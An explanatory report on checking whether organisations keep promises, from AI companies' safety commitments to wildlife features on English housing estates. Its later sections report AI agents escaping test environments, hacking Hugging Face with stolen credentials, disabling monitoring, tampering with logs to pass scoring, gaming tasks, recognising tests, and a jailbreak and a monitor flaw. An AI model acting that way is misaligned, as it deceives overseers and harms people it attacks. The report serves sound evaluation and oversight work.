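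Some of the high scores are also misleading. The companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them received credit without making models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. A promise about images that a company never generates should be classified as "not triggered" rather than "delivered". Scoring companies on commitments that barely applied to them also lowered other scores, since several signatories largely do not develop models and so had few weights to protect.

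The result for information sharing also depended on the choice of indicator. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining a forum where companies can share information about risks, because all had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models for testing.

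### Whether silence should count as failure

In this scoring system, a zero can mean either that the researchers found a document that was not good enough or that they found nothing. Either way, the company may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

Wang and colleagues recognise this but defend their approach, noting that the companies made their promises publicly, to a government, and have said they support transparency. They add that using only the companies' own publications treats all the companies alike, because each can raise its score by publishing more. Wang and colleagues accept that describing security measures in full could help an attacker. But at least one company had published enough to meet each of the three indicators on model weights, so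 they argue that the others could probably say more without harm.

This is a good reason to ask companies to publish more, but a company that published no evidence may still have kept its promise. The figures are best read as the share of indicators for which a company has published adequate evidence. On that reading, OpenAI's 83% means that it had done so for 25 of the 30 indicators, not that it had kept 83% of its promises.

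The score could be too high as well as too low, since the documents behind each score of 1 came from the company. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the researchers did not accept every claim. Salesforce said that its bug bounty met the commitment to reward outsiders for finding flaws, but it got no credit because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

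Leaving out every zero would be worse. On model weights, the companies earned 8 of 48 possible points. If they had published nothing on the 40 items scored zero, and an evaluator dropped those items as unverifiable, the delivery rate would be 8 out of 8, or 100%. The evaluator should instead report that the companies published adequate evidence for 8 of 48 items, and that there was too little public evidence to judge the other 40.

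Silence is stronger evidence of non-delivery for some commitments than for others. A bug bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has never announced one has almost certainly not delivered it. Wang and colleagues found low scores here too. The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. By contrast, a company could run an excellent programme to detect insider threats without telling anyone. But disclosing that the programme exists would probably reveal little, so silence is still weak evidence that there isn't one.

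An evaluator could apply these rules:

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The company promised to publish something and did not | Not delivered |
| The promised thing cannot work unless the public knows about it, and a thorough search finds no sign of it | Not delivered |
| The company promised an internal practice and has published nothing about it | Cannot be verified |
| The evaluator asked for a specific record of the practice and the company refused | Cannot be verified, with the refusal and any reason noted |
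| The company promised the evaluator access to the record and then refused | Practice cannot be verified; promise of access not delivered |

Noting refusals separately means a company still faces some consequence if it withholds its records. It also lets readers distinguish a company that ignored a reasonable request from one that nobody asked.

### Asking the company directly

A questionnaire makes silence easier to interpret, because the company has seen the question. It also lets the evaluator ask every company for the same details. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, asked companies whether independent organisations had tested a particular model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

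xAI answered no. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected the answer that it had commissioned outside testing, but added that it intended to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. OpenAI said yes and named five outside testers of its o3 model, including the American and British government AI institutes and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. It also listed the subjects that each one covered.

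These answers deserve different amounts of trust. xAI had little reason to invent an unflattering answer, so its "no" is fairly strong evidence. OpenAI's answer is useful mainly because others can check it: an evaluator could ask METR whether it had tested o3, when, and on what. Zhipu named nobody the evaluator could ask, and its explanation describes an intention, so the evaluator should not record the testing as delivered.

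By asking follow-up questions, the Future of Life Institute got a much better description of the testing, including its limits, than a yes-or-no question would have produced, but all of it came from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. Testers could publish findings from their own independent tests of the released model, but they needed approval to publish results from before release. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

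An open request for a written statement gives the company more freedom. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed a February 2024 accord against the deceptive use of AI in elections. It asked those that had also signed the White House commitments to report on both. The center listed the documents it already had and asked each company to report by 16 January 2025 what specific actions it had taken on each numbered commitment.

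The replies varied widely. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered the same day and pointed to an update it had published in October. Arm, a chip designer, sent one paragraph about technical standards for tracing the origin of digital content. Amazon (2025) replied twelve days late with a general statement that did not follow the numbered list. Google replied a day late and went through the White House commitments one at a time.

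Google's reply was the easiest to compare with the promises, but some of its points did not show whether a promise had been kept. On protecting model weights, Google wrote that it kept its models within its own infrastructure, "where we can apply our Secure AI Framework", and mentioned an industry coalition on AI security that it had helped to start. Neither point shows who can copy the weights or whether anyone monitors them. An evaluator should compare each statement with the test in the register and set aside any that address the subject but not the test.

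Amazon made a more useful claim when it said that it built invisible watermarks into the output of Nova Canvas and Nova Reel, its models for generating images and video. An evaluator with access to the models and a suitable detector could generate images and check them for the watermark. Amazon's assurance that "we continue to invest in AI safety and security" is of little use to an evaluator, because any spending, however small, would make it true.

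Even a poor reply gives the evaluator a dated statement from an identifiable person at the company, which others can later compare with what happened. But the company decides what to include, and may leave the reply to its press office. Arm's statement, for example, came from a senior director of corporate communications. An evaluator can get around this by asking for a particular document, such as the minutes of the last safety review, instead of a description of progress.

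### Records obtained by compulsion

A subpoena is a legal demand for information, unlike a questionnaire, which a company can ignore. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He was investigating an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

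On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

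For an evaluator, the central allegation concerns a continuing practice. The attorney general's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. The office alleges that the company instead ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Checking this would require the exact wording and date of each assurance and the monitoring logs for the same period. Public documents are unlikely to include the logs, but evaluators embedded in a company may be able to see such records.

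The lawsuit also shows how a figure can change meaning as people repeat it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that agents had slipped out of its control over 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases reported by the company, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Yet AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could easily suggest 80 similar attacks. To interpret the figure, an evaluator would need OpenAI's definition of losing control, the severity of each case and the total number of test runs. A company that looks harder for such cases will also tend to find more.

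The subpoena may not have produced much else. The Vanguard USA, relying on a report by CyberScoop, quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is one side's account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the complaint is accurate, seven weeks under subpoena had yielded little more than a thorough search of the public record would have. The lawsuit could produce more, since a judge can order a party to hand over documents.

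Documents that emerge in court are not a balanced sample either, because each side chooses those that help its case. Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites its October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Companies may conclude that candid reports will be used against them and publish less, unless the law requires them to report such failures.

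## Evidence from inspecting sites

An evaluator who visits a site can see what is there instead of relying on the organisation's account. An hour's walk can establish more reliably than any completion report whether ten bat boxes are hanging on the trees. But inspectors usually see only some of the sites, and each one on only a day or two, so the evaluator has to decide which sites to visit, how many items to check and whether to tell anyone in advance.

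### How researchers checked 42 housing estates

When an English council grants planning permission, it attaches conditions that the developer must meet by law, often including measures to help wildlife. In the summer of 2024, for *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) checked whether developers had kept such promises on 42 new estates with 5,935 houses. The campaign group Wild Justice commissioned the work from this team of two university researchers and a council ecologist.

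The researchers chose five local planning authorities that differed in their habitats, their mix of town and country, and the pressure on them to build. They then picked six to ten estates in each. An estate needed at least 10 houses, planning permission from 2012 or later, and some wildlife measures to check. The developer had to have finished the estate or a distinct phase of it, and the council had to have put enough documents online to show what the developer had promised.

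That last rule could have affected the result, because councils that file their papers well may also supervise developers well, in which case developers elsewhere would do worse. The sample also overrepresented large national housebuilders, which built 57% of the estates but supply about 40% of new homes.

For each estate, the researchers collected the ecological surveys, planting and drainage plans, plans for bird and bat boxes, and management plans covering matters such as when to mow the grass. They compiled a commitment register with 6,280 entries from these documents.

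Developers' promises were not always clear. On one large site in south-east England, an ecologist's report proposed 45 bird and bat boxes, while a plan for the whole site showed 41. The government then granted permission without specifying a number. The plan for the second phase showed four boxes, and the developer promised six more after the council's ecologist objected. The researchers found one bird box and no bat boxes on the site. The developer clearly fell short, but the size of the shortfall depends on which document the evaluator treats as the promise.

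Two people visited 38 of the 42 estates, either together or separately, so that one could catch what the other missed. They walked every street, looked at every house for boxes and checked every tree in public open space. They scored what they found as follows:

- For trees and boxes, they divided the number present by the number on the plans. A living tree scored 1, a tree in poor health 0.5, and a dead or clearly dying tree 0.
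- For meadows, hedges and scrub, they counted each separate area as one item, whatever its size.
- For hedgehog highways, which are gaps that let hedgehogs pass through fences and walls, they gave each estate a single yes or no.

They ignored private gardens because, when a tree was missing, they could not tell whether the developer had never planted it or the homeowner had removed it. They also dropped any item they could not get close enough to see. This amounts to judging those items "cannot be verified" and leaving them out of the denominator. That is reasonable here because a fence around a wood has little bearing on whether the developer put boxes in it.

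The season also affected what inspectors could see. *How to audit a new build housing development* (Chapman and Tait, 2026), a guide for volunteers, recommends visiting between late April and September, when the leaves show which trees are alive. But leaves also hide boxes mounted on trees, so the researchers in the 2024 study left out any they could not be sure were missing. This probably helped the developers slightly, since the researchers always counted a box that anyone spotted. A second visit in winter would have solved this problem.

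Other rules favoured the developers too. A tree of the wrong species still scored 1 if it was native and the overall mix was close to the plan. Meadows required more judgement, because the researchers had to compare the plants they found with the seed mix on the plan. The researchers do not report how often two surveyors agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the scores depended on who surveyed the site.

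### What they found and how they counted it

The researchers found 53% of the promised features, or 34% without the trees. The results varied greatly by type of feature:

| Feature | Promised | Found | Delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Native hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Wildflower grasslands | 194 | 79 | 41% |
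| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Woodland-edge seed mixes | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Hedgehog highways | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Shelters for hibernating animals | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The study's text gives slightly different figures for some of these counts, such as 467 promised bird boxes and six shelters found. The differences are too small to change the overall result.

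Chapman and colleagues do not give the formula behind the 53%, but their published results allow several calculations:

| Calculation | Delivery rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the 42 estates' own rates | 53.0% |
| All items added together | 53.7% |
| All items except trees added together | 34.0% |
| Average of the rates for all 16 types of feature | 38.0% |

The headline figure therefore seems to be the average across estates, while the 34% comes from adding up items. The two methods give almost the same result when trees are included. Trees make up 74% of the items, so they dominate any total that counts each item equally. Weighting every type of feature equally lowers the rate to 38%. None of these figures measures how much wildlife value the developers delivered, because one street tree counts as much as a meadow.

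Delivery rates for individual estates ranged from 0% to 95%. The estate that scored 0% was small and should have had three bat boxes to replace a roost the developer had demolished. Some estates scored high because their plans required little, so a high delivery rate does not show that a plan was adequate.

Average rates were similar for national (53%), regional (56%) and local builders (51%), and estates by the same builder often differed considerably. Chapman and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the planning system rather than with a particular kind of company. This is plausible, but the sample included only six estates by local builders, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Averages for the five councils ranged from 44% to 64%, but the researchers visited so few estates in each that this gap could reflect either real differences between councils or chance.

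### How far to trust the result

The study had not been peer reviewed when Chapman and Tait summarised it for a general audience in *Property developers installing as few as half of promised ecological features*. Wild Justice campaigns for stronger protection of wildlife, so a low delivery rate suited its purposes. However, the researchers used generous scoring rules and published their method, which anyone can try on another estate. This is evidence that they did not set out to find failure.

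Outsiders cannot repeat the count at the original 42 sites, though, because the researchers did not name them. They had sensible reasons, including legal action already under way over one estate and too few sites to judge any single builder. But this also prevents builders from challenging their scores, and the study includes no replies from them. A builder might, for instance, have had receipts for boxes that later disappeared.

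The industry has taken positions on related subjects, though not in reply to the study. England's biodiversity net gain policy now requires most developments to increase biodiversity by at least 10% of the site's original value, on the site or elsewhere. The Home Builders Federation, a trade body, supports the principle in *Home building industry calls for reforms to Biodiversity Net Gain* but objects that the policy is putting increasing pressure on housebuilding.

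Almost 30 housebuilders have also voluntarily committed to a bird-nesting brick or box for every new home and a hedgehog highway in every new development, according to Homes England, the government's housing agency. An evaluator could easily check the bird-box commitment by counting homes and boxes. It is much more ambitious than the plans for the 42 estates, which included one bird box for every 13 homes, though the surveyors found one for every 52.

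### An earlier audit with a much higher figure

Drayson (2012), in *An evaluation of ecological impact assessment in England*, visited seven completed developments and compared them with the ecological chapters of their environmental impact assessments. Developers of certain large projects must carry out these assessments before they get permission. Developers had at least partly implemented 84.1% of the measures that could be audited.

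The two studies counted different things, so their results do not show that developers became less reliable between 2012 and 2024. If a developer put up two of ten promised bat boxes, Chapman and colleagues would score this as 20%, but it would presumably be a success in a count of measures "at least partly" implemented. A developer who did 40% of the work on every measure would score 40% by the first method and 100% by the second.

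Drayson also relied on developers, consultants and councils for access to sites and data. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could have refused, so the seven sites may have been better than average. Chapman and colleagues avoided most of this problem by inspecting only places open to the public.

Drayson's thesis also checked whether measures had worked. It compared the results of ten measures to create or manage grassland and waterside habitats with the goals in the developers' own documents. Only three of the ten had met their goals, so an evaluator who looked only at the 84.1% would have had far too favourable an impression of the habitats. Developments with better impact assessments had implemented more of their measures, but the quality of the assessment was not significantly linked to how well the measures worked.

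Even perfect delivery may not help wildlife if the measure itself is poor. The study described in the British Ecological Society's *Evaluation of Ecological Mitigation Measures in Practice* concluded that policy should emphasise avoiding harm more, instead of relying on unproven measures. Chapman and colleagues found an extreme example in the East Midlands, where a developer fenced off a small patch of grass for nesting skylarks between houses, a footpath and a main road. Skylarks need open ground, and the ecologists involved had warned in writing that the site was unsuitable. The developer put up a large sign about the scheme but never sowed the promised meadow mix.

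### How many items to check

An evaluator with thousands of items to check may have time for only a sample. A simple formula gives the number of checks needed to find out whether there are any failures at all.

Suppose that a share p of the items have failed. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, so n independent checks all find sound items with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

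1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the items have failed, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Rarer failures need many more checks:

| Share of items that have failed | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers apply to long lists. On a short list, the evaluator needs fewer checks because each one reduces the number of items left. If two of 40 trees are dead, checking 31 different trees gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dead tree.

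The same reasoning shows how much an evaluator can conclude when none of n checks finds a failure. The highest failure rate, p, still reasonably consistent with this result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

An evaluator who checks 60 trees and finds them all alive can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% are dead. On an estate with 1,000 trees, about 50 could still be dead. "We found no problems" means little unless the evaluator also gives the number of checks.

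Both formulas require random selection, so the evaluator should number the items in the register and draw numbers at random to choose the sample. The 59 trees nearest the entrance would be a poor sample, because a developer trying to sell houses has the most reason to replace dead trees there.

Estimating the delivery rate takes a larger sample than finding one failure does. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the share of items delivered. With 868 items sampled and a rate near 50%, this is about 3 percentage points either way.

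### Why 868 boxes give less information than they seem to

Boxes on the same estate tend to be present or missing together, so the 868 bat and bird boxes the surveyors looked for were not 868 independent tests of whether developers keep their promises. Chapman and colleagues suggest that builders often miss boxes that belong inside walls because these appear on different drawings from the ones used for construction. If a site manager never sees the right drawing, every such box on the estate will be missing, and a surveyor who has already found ten missing will learn little from checking an eleventh.

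Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-site correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if boxes on the same estate are no more alike than boxes on different estates, and 1 if every estate has either all its boxes or none. With an average of m items per site, the effective sample size is:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The 42 estates had an average of 20.7 promised boxes each. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19.7 × 0.3, or about 6.9. The 868 boxes then give about as much information as 126 independent ones, and the margin of error near 50% widens from about 3 to 9 percentage points. The surveyors found 25% of the boxes. At that level the margin is about 8 points, so the plausible range is roughly 18% to 33%, and about two thirds of the boxes would be missing even at the top of it.

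The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, since the study does not list the boxes by estate. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample would be about 293. The margin also covers only chance variation from random sampling, and the researchers did not pick their estates at random. They tried to count every box on the estates they visited, so the uncertainty is about how well those estates represent others.

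Under the same formula, doubling the number of boxes on each of the 42 estates would raise the effective sample only from 126 to about 133. Visiting 84 estates with the original number of boxes on each would double it to about 252. Evaluators should therefore generally visit more sites and check fewer items on each, unless travel is very expensive.

Clustering can also invalidate the calculation that 59 checks are enough. Suppose that 5% of developers installed no boxes and the rest installed all of them. An evaluator who checks 59 boxes on one estate has a 5% chance of finding a failure, rather than 95%, because every box on that estate will give the same result. The same problem arises in tests of AI safeguards if many of the test prompts use the same trick.

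### What a visit cannot show

An inspector who finds no bat box can't always tell whether it was never installed or was later taken down by a resident or dislodged by a storm. Residents can't easily remove a box from inside a brick wall, yet the surveyors found only 32% of the boxes that should have been inside walls, compared with 39% of those that should have been on the outside of houses. Most of the missing built-in boxes were therefore probably never installed. Delivery notes or dated photographs from handover would help settle the remaining cases.

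Inspectors also cannot see buried or enclosed work. A shelter for hibernating animals, for example, may be rubble and branches under soil and turf, which is easy to miss once grass has grown over it. Sometimes the only way to check such work is to open it up and measure it, as engineers did when they dug samples from village roads in Indonesia. Otherwise, someone has to inspect the work before the builders cover it.

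Inspectors learn little about quality over time from a single visit. The researchers visited one northern estate in both April and August, and many newly planted trees that seemed to be thriving in April were dead by August. The estate would have scored much higher if they had gone only in April. They warn that even their summer counts probably overstate how many trees will survive, because a tree can take a long time to die.

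A feature can be present but still faulty. Surveyors found bird boxes installed upside down and ponds completely covered by bulrushes. The plan for one replacement orchard specified rare local apple varieties, but the nursery labels that contractors had left on the trees showed common ones such as Golden Delicious. In most of the other replacement orchards, the surveyors could not tell which varieties the young trees were.

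An inspector also cannot always tell who is at fault. If a promised wildflower meadow looks like a lawn, the developer may never have sown it, or a maintenance company may have mown it every fortnight until the flowers disappeared. Chapman and colleagues could not always separate these causes, so their rates cover both developers and maintenance contractors. An evaluator who wants to hold the developer responsible therefore has good reason to check site findings against records such as seed invoices and mowing contracts.

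### Announced and unannounced visits

Announced visits are least reliable for checking things that are quick and cheap to fix. A developer who knows an inspector is coming can put up bat boxes and remove or replace dead trees beforehand, but cannot grow a meadow in a week. Signs of age help a little, since a spotless bat box on a five-year-old house may have gone up only recently.

When the threat of inspection gets the boxes installed, the bats benefit, but the evaluator can no longer use that estate to estimate what happened on estates that nobody inspected. Work done for the visit may also not last. The evaluator should record it as late delivery, if the dates can be established, and check again later.

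Developers in England have had little reason to prepare for inspections of wildlife measures. Chapman and colleagues report that most council enforcement teams only respond to complaints, because they lack the staff to check estates routinely. The Construction Index's *House-builders exposed for cheating on nature commitments* (2025) cites research by the Royal Town Planning Institute in which 80% of enforcement officers said there were too few staff for the workload. Maidstone Council, by contrast, employs an officer who visits sites, orders developers to provide what is missing, and has begun prosecuting some that did not replace dozens of dead trees.

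An evaluator who arrives unannounced may find the gates locked and nobody available to explain why a pond is not where it was planned. On a working site, it can also be dangerous. A sensible compromise is to visit public areas first without notice, then arrange access to everything else. If the organisation has to agree to the inspection, the evaluator can announce a period of several weeks but keep the date and the choice of items secret until arrival.

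An evaluator with enough sites can also measure how much advance notice affects what inspectors find. Suppose the evaluator gives two weeks' notice to a random half of 40 estates and no notice to the rest. If the estates given notice have 80% of their boxes and the others have 60%, the notice probably accounts for much of the gap, although some of it could be chance because the boxes are clustered within estates. The 60% would then be the better estimate for estates that had no warning.

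## Evidence from inspecting deployed AI systems and the companies behind them

Anyone with an account can test an AI product, much as anyone can walk round a finished estate and look for bat boxes. But customers cannot see whether companies keep their promises about how they train, monitor and use their models internally. In 2026 a few outside evaluators began checking these promises from inside the companies, on terms that varied greatly between them.

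### Testing the product as sold

If a company promises that its chatbot will refuse to help with a certain kind of crime, an evaluator can open an ordinary account, ask for such help, and count the refusals. The test should include several wordings of each request, because a filter that catches only the most obvious wording is weak. It should also include harmless requests on the same subject, since a system that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The evaluator needs to send each request several times, because a model's answers vary, and keep a dated copy of every answer.

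Using an ordinary account has the same advantage as visiting an estate unannounced, because the company cannot treat the evaluator differently from other customers. But the company may suspend the account, and the evaluator cannot tell whether a request got through because the filter missed it or because the company had switched the filter off.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains what a report on a third-party evaluation should contain. OpenAI asks evaluators to specify which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards withstand an attack, or how it compares with other models under equal conditions. Each claim needs a different test. An evaluator measuring what a model can do should give it good tools and plenty of computing time, while one comparing models has to keep the conditions fixed, even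 if they don't suit every model.

An evaluator who mistakes a model's refusal for inability can reach the wrong verdict on a promise. If a company promises extra protections once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, the evaluator first has to find out whether it can. A model that refuses the test tasks may look incapable, and the evaluator might wrongly record the promise as "not triggered". OpenAI therefore recommends reporting whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they spoiled.

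Tests can also understate a model's capabilities if testers put in too little effort. OpenAI cites a simulated cyberattack exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Allowing the model to use 100 million tokens (chunks of text) instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

Other errors make a model look too capable. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

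An evaluator testing a safeguard has to decide whom the safeguard is supposed to stop. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them, and they built a tool to apply it repeatedly. If an evaluator had only sent those requests in plain language and counted refusals, the safeguard might have looked excellent. That count would be evidence about casual misuse, but checking a promise that the safeguard will withstand experts requires having experts attack it.

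OpenAI has an interest in how others test its products, but its advice to use the strongest realistic setup works against that interest, since such a setup tends to reveal more dangerous abilities. OpenAI also warns that testers with too large a budget could exaggerate a problem. This is true, but it could serve as an excuse to dismiss an unwelcome result. Evaluators can guard against this by agreeing on the attacker's skills and budget before the test.

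### Matching the test to what customers use

A safety result applies to a particular version of a model with particular settings, tools and filters. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

Testing before release often involves checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of its development. OpenAI has given outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute questionnaire, the company said that testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the released product if the company trained the model further or added filters. The evaluator should therefore record which copy each result came from and repeat part of the test on the public product. If the launch candidate refused 95 of 100 requests and the public product refuses 80, the evaluator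 should ask the company to explain the difference.

A company may offer the same model through its own app, through a programming interface that other businesses build on, and through cloud providers. If the filter is built into the app, customers who use the programming interface may have less protection. An evaluator who tests only the app therefore has no basis for judging the other two.

Safeguards can also fail after a successful test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. If such a gap lasted from the start of February to the end of December, an evaluator who tested the product every January would miss it. Monthly tests would fall within the gap eleven times, but they would reveal it only if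 they included the kind of request the filters were missing.

An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore spread the tests across versions, access routes and dates instead of sending thousands of requests through one app on one afternoon. Similarly, a sample of bat boxes is more informative if it covers many estates. For each promise, the register should list the combinations tested, so that readers can see which were not.

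### When a model recognises the test

A housing developer who expects an inspector can replace dead trees before the visit. Similarly, an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, even if the company has done nothing to prepare it.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo created situations in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure was 0% in comparison samples where high scores did not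 carry these risks.

The high scores are good evidence that the model did not sandbag in these tests, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it thought nobody was testing it. The samples in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test are somewhat reassuring, since nearly all of them must have scored well too, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

An earlier experiment showed that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo described training meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. The training cut the rate of covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The researchers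 then edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed statements that the situation was a test and decreased when they added such statements. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests more often.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be better or worse at spotting a test. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary work and report separately on the samples in which the model showed signs of recognising the test. They can also study records of the model's real use, but the company holds most of these, so evaluators usually need its cooperation.

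### From reviewing company reports to testing internal systems

In spring 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information that customers never see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and details of how it used and monitored AI internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped test environments or invented results. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could publish.

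METR had less evidence when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It used the report and non-public material from the company. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to a staff survey on how people used the models, citing the sample size, the wording and earlier research on how poorly people answer such questions. METR could find weaknesses in the company's argument by reviewing it, but had less basis for making its own estimate.

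Evaluators can learn more by trying to defeat a company's internal safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

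The inspectors found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Nobody could have discovered that vulnerability by testing ChatGPT, because the monitor watched OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. In a commitment register, "OpenAI will fix the flaws" would therefore stay marked "cannot be verified" until someone repeated the attacks. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so a new test would also need to cover the added parts.

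### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days in total working on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was a Redwood Research employee working for METR under contract. OpenAI initially gave them two days but invited them back twice, partly because of problems with the data they had received.

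The investigators examined records of what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had given them a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Within four hours they found a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

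Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as saying that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators estimated that the AI analysis would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI covered the cost.

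Most of the AI analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, published in The Indian Express, reports that Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI reading the record did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

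Using two AI reviewers built on similar models is a failure of triangulation, because they can easily share an error and the second adds little to the first. It would be better to have people read a random sample of the records and compare their conclusions with the AI's, or to use a model from another developer for the second review. Neither would remove the problem, but comparing human and AI readings of a few hundred records would show how often the AI misses something.

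The credulity affects some findings more than others. The message board existed, and anyone with access to the records can read the messages. The investigators' conclusion that agents rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by humans is less certain, because a credulous reader is likely to accept an innocent explanation.

OpenAI decided which period the investigators could examine. The Indian Express reports that the agents' unauthorised activity lasted two months, but the investigation covered only the week of the attack. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the longer period, in less depth than the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and put out of reach of its own researchers.

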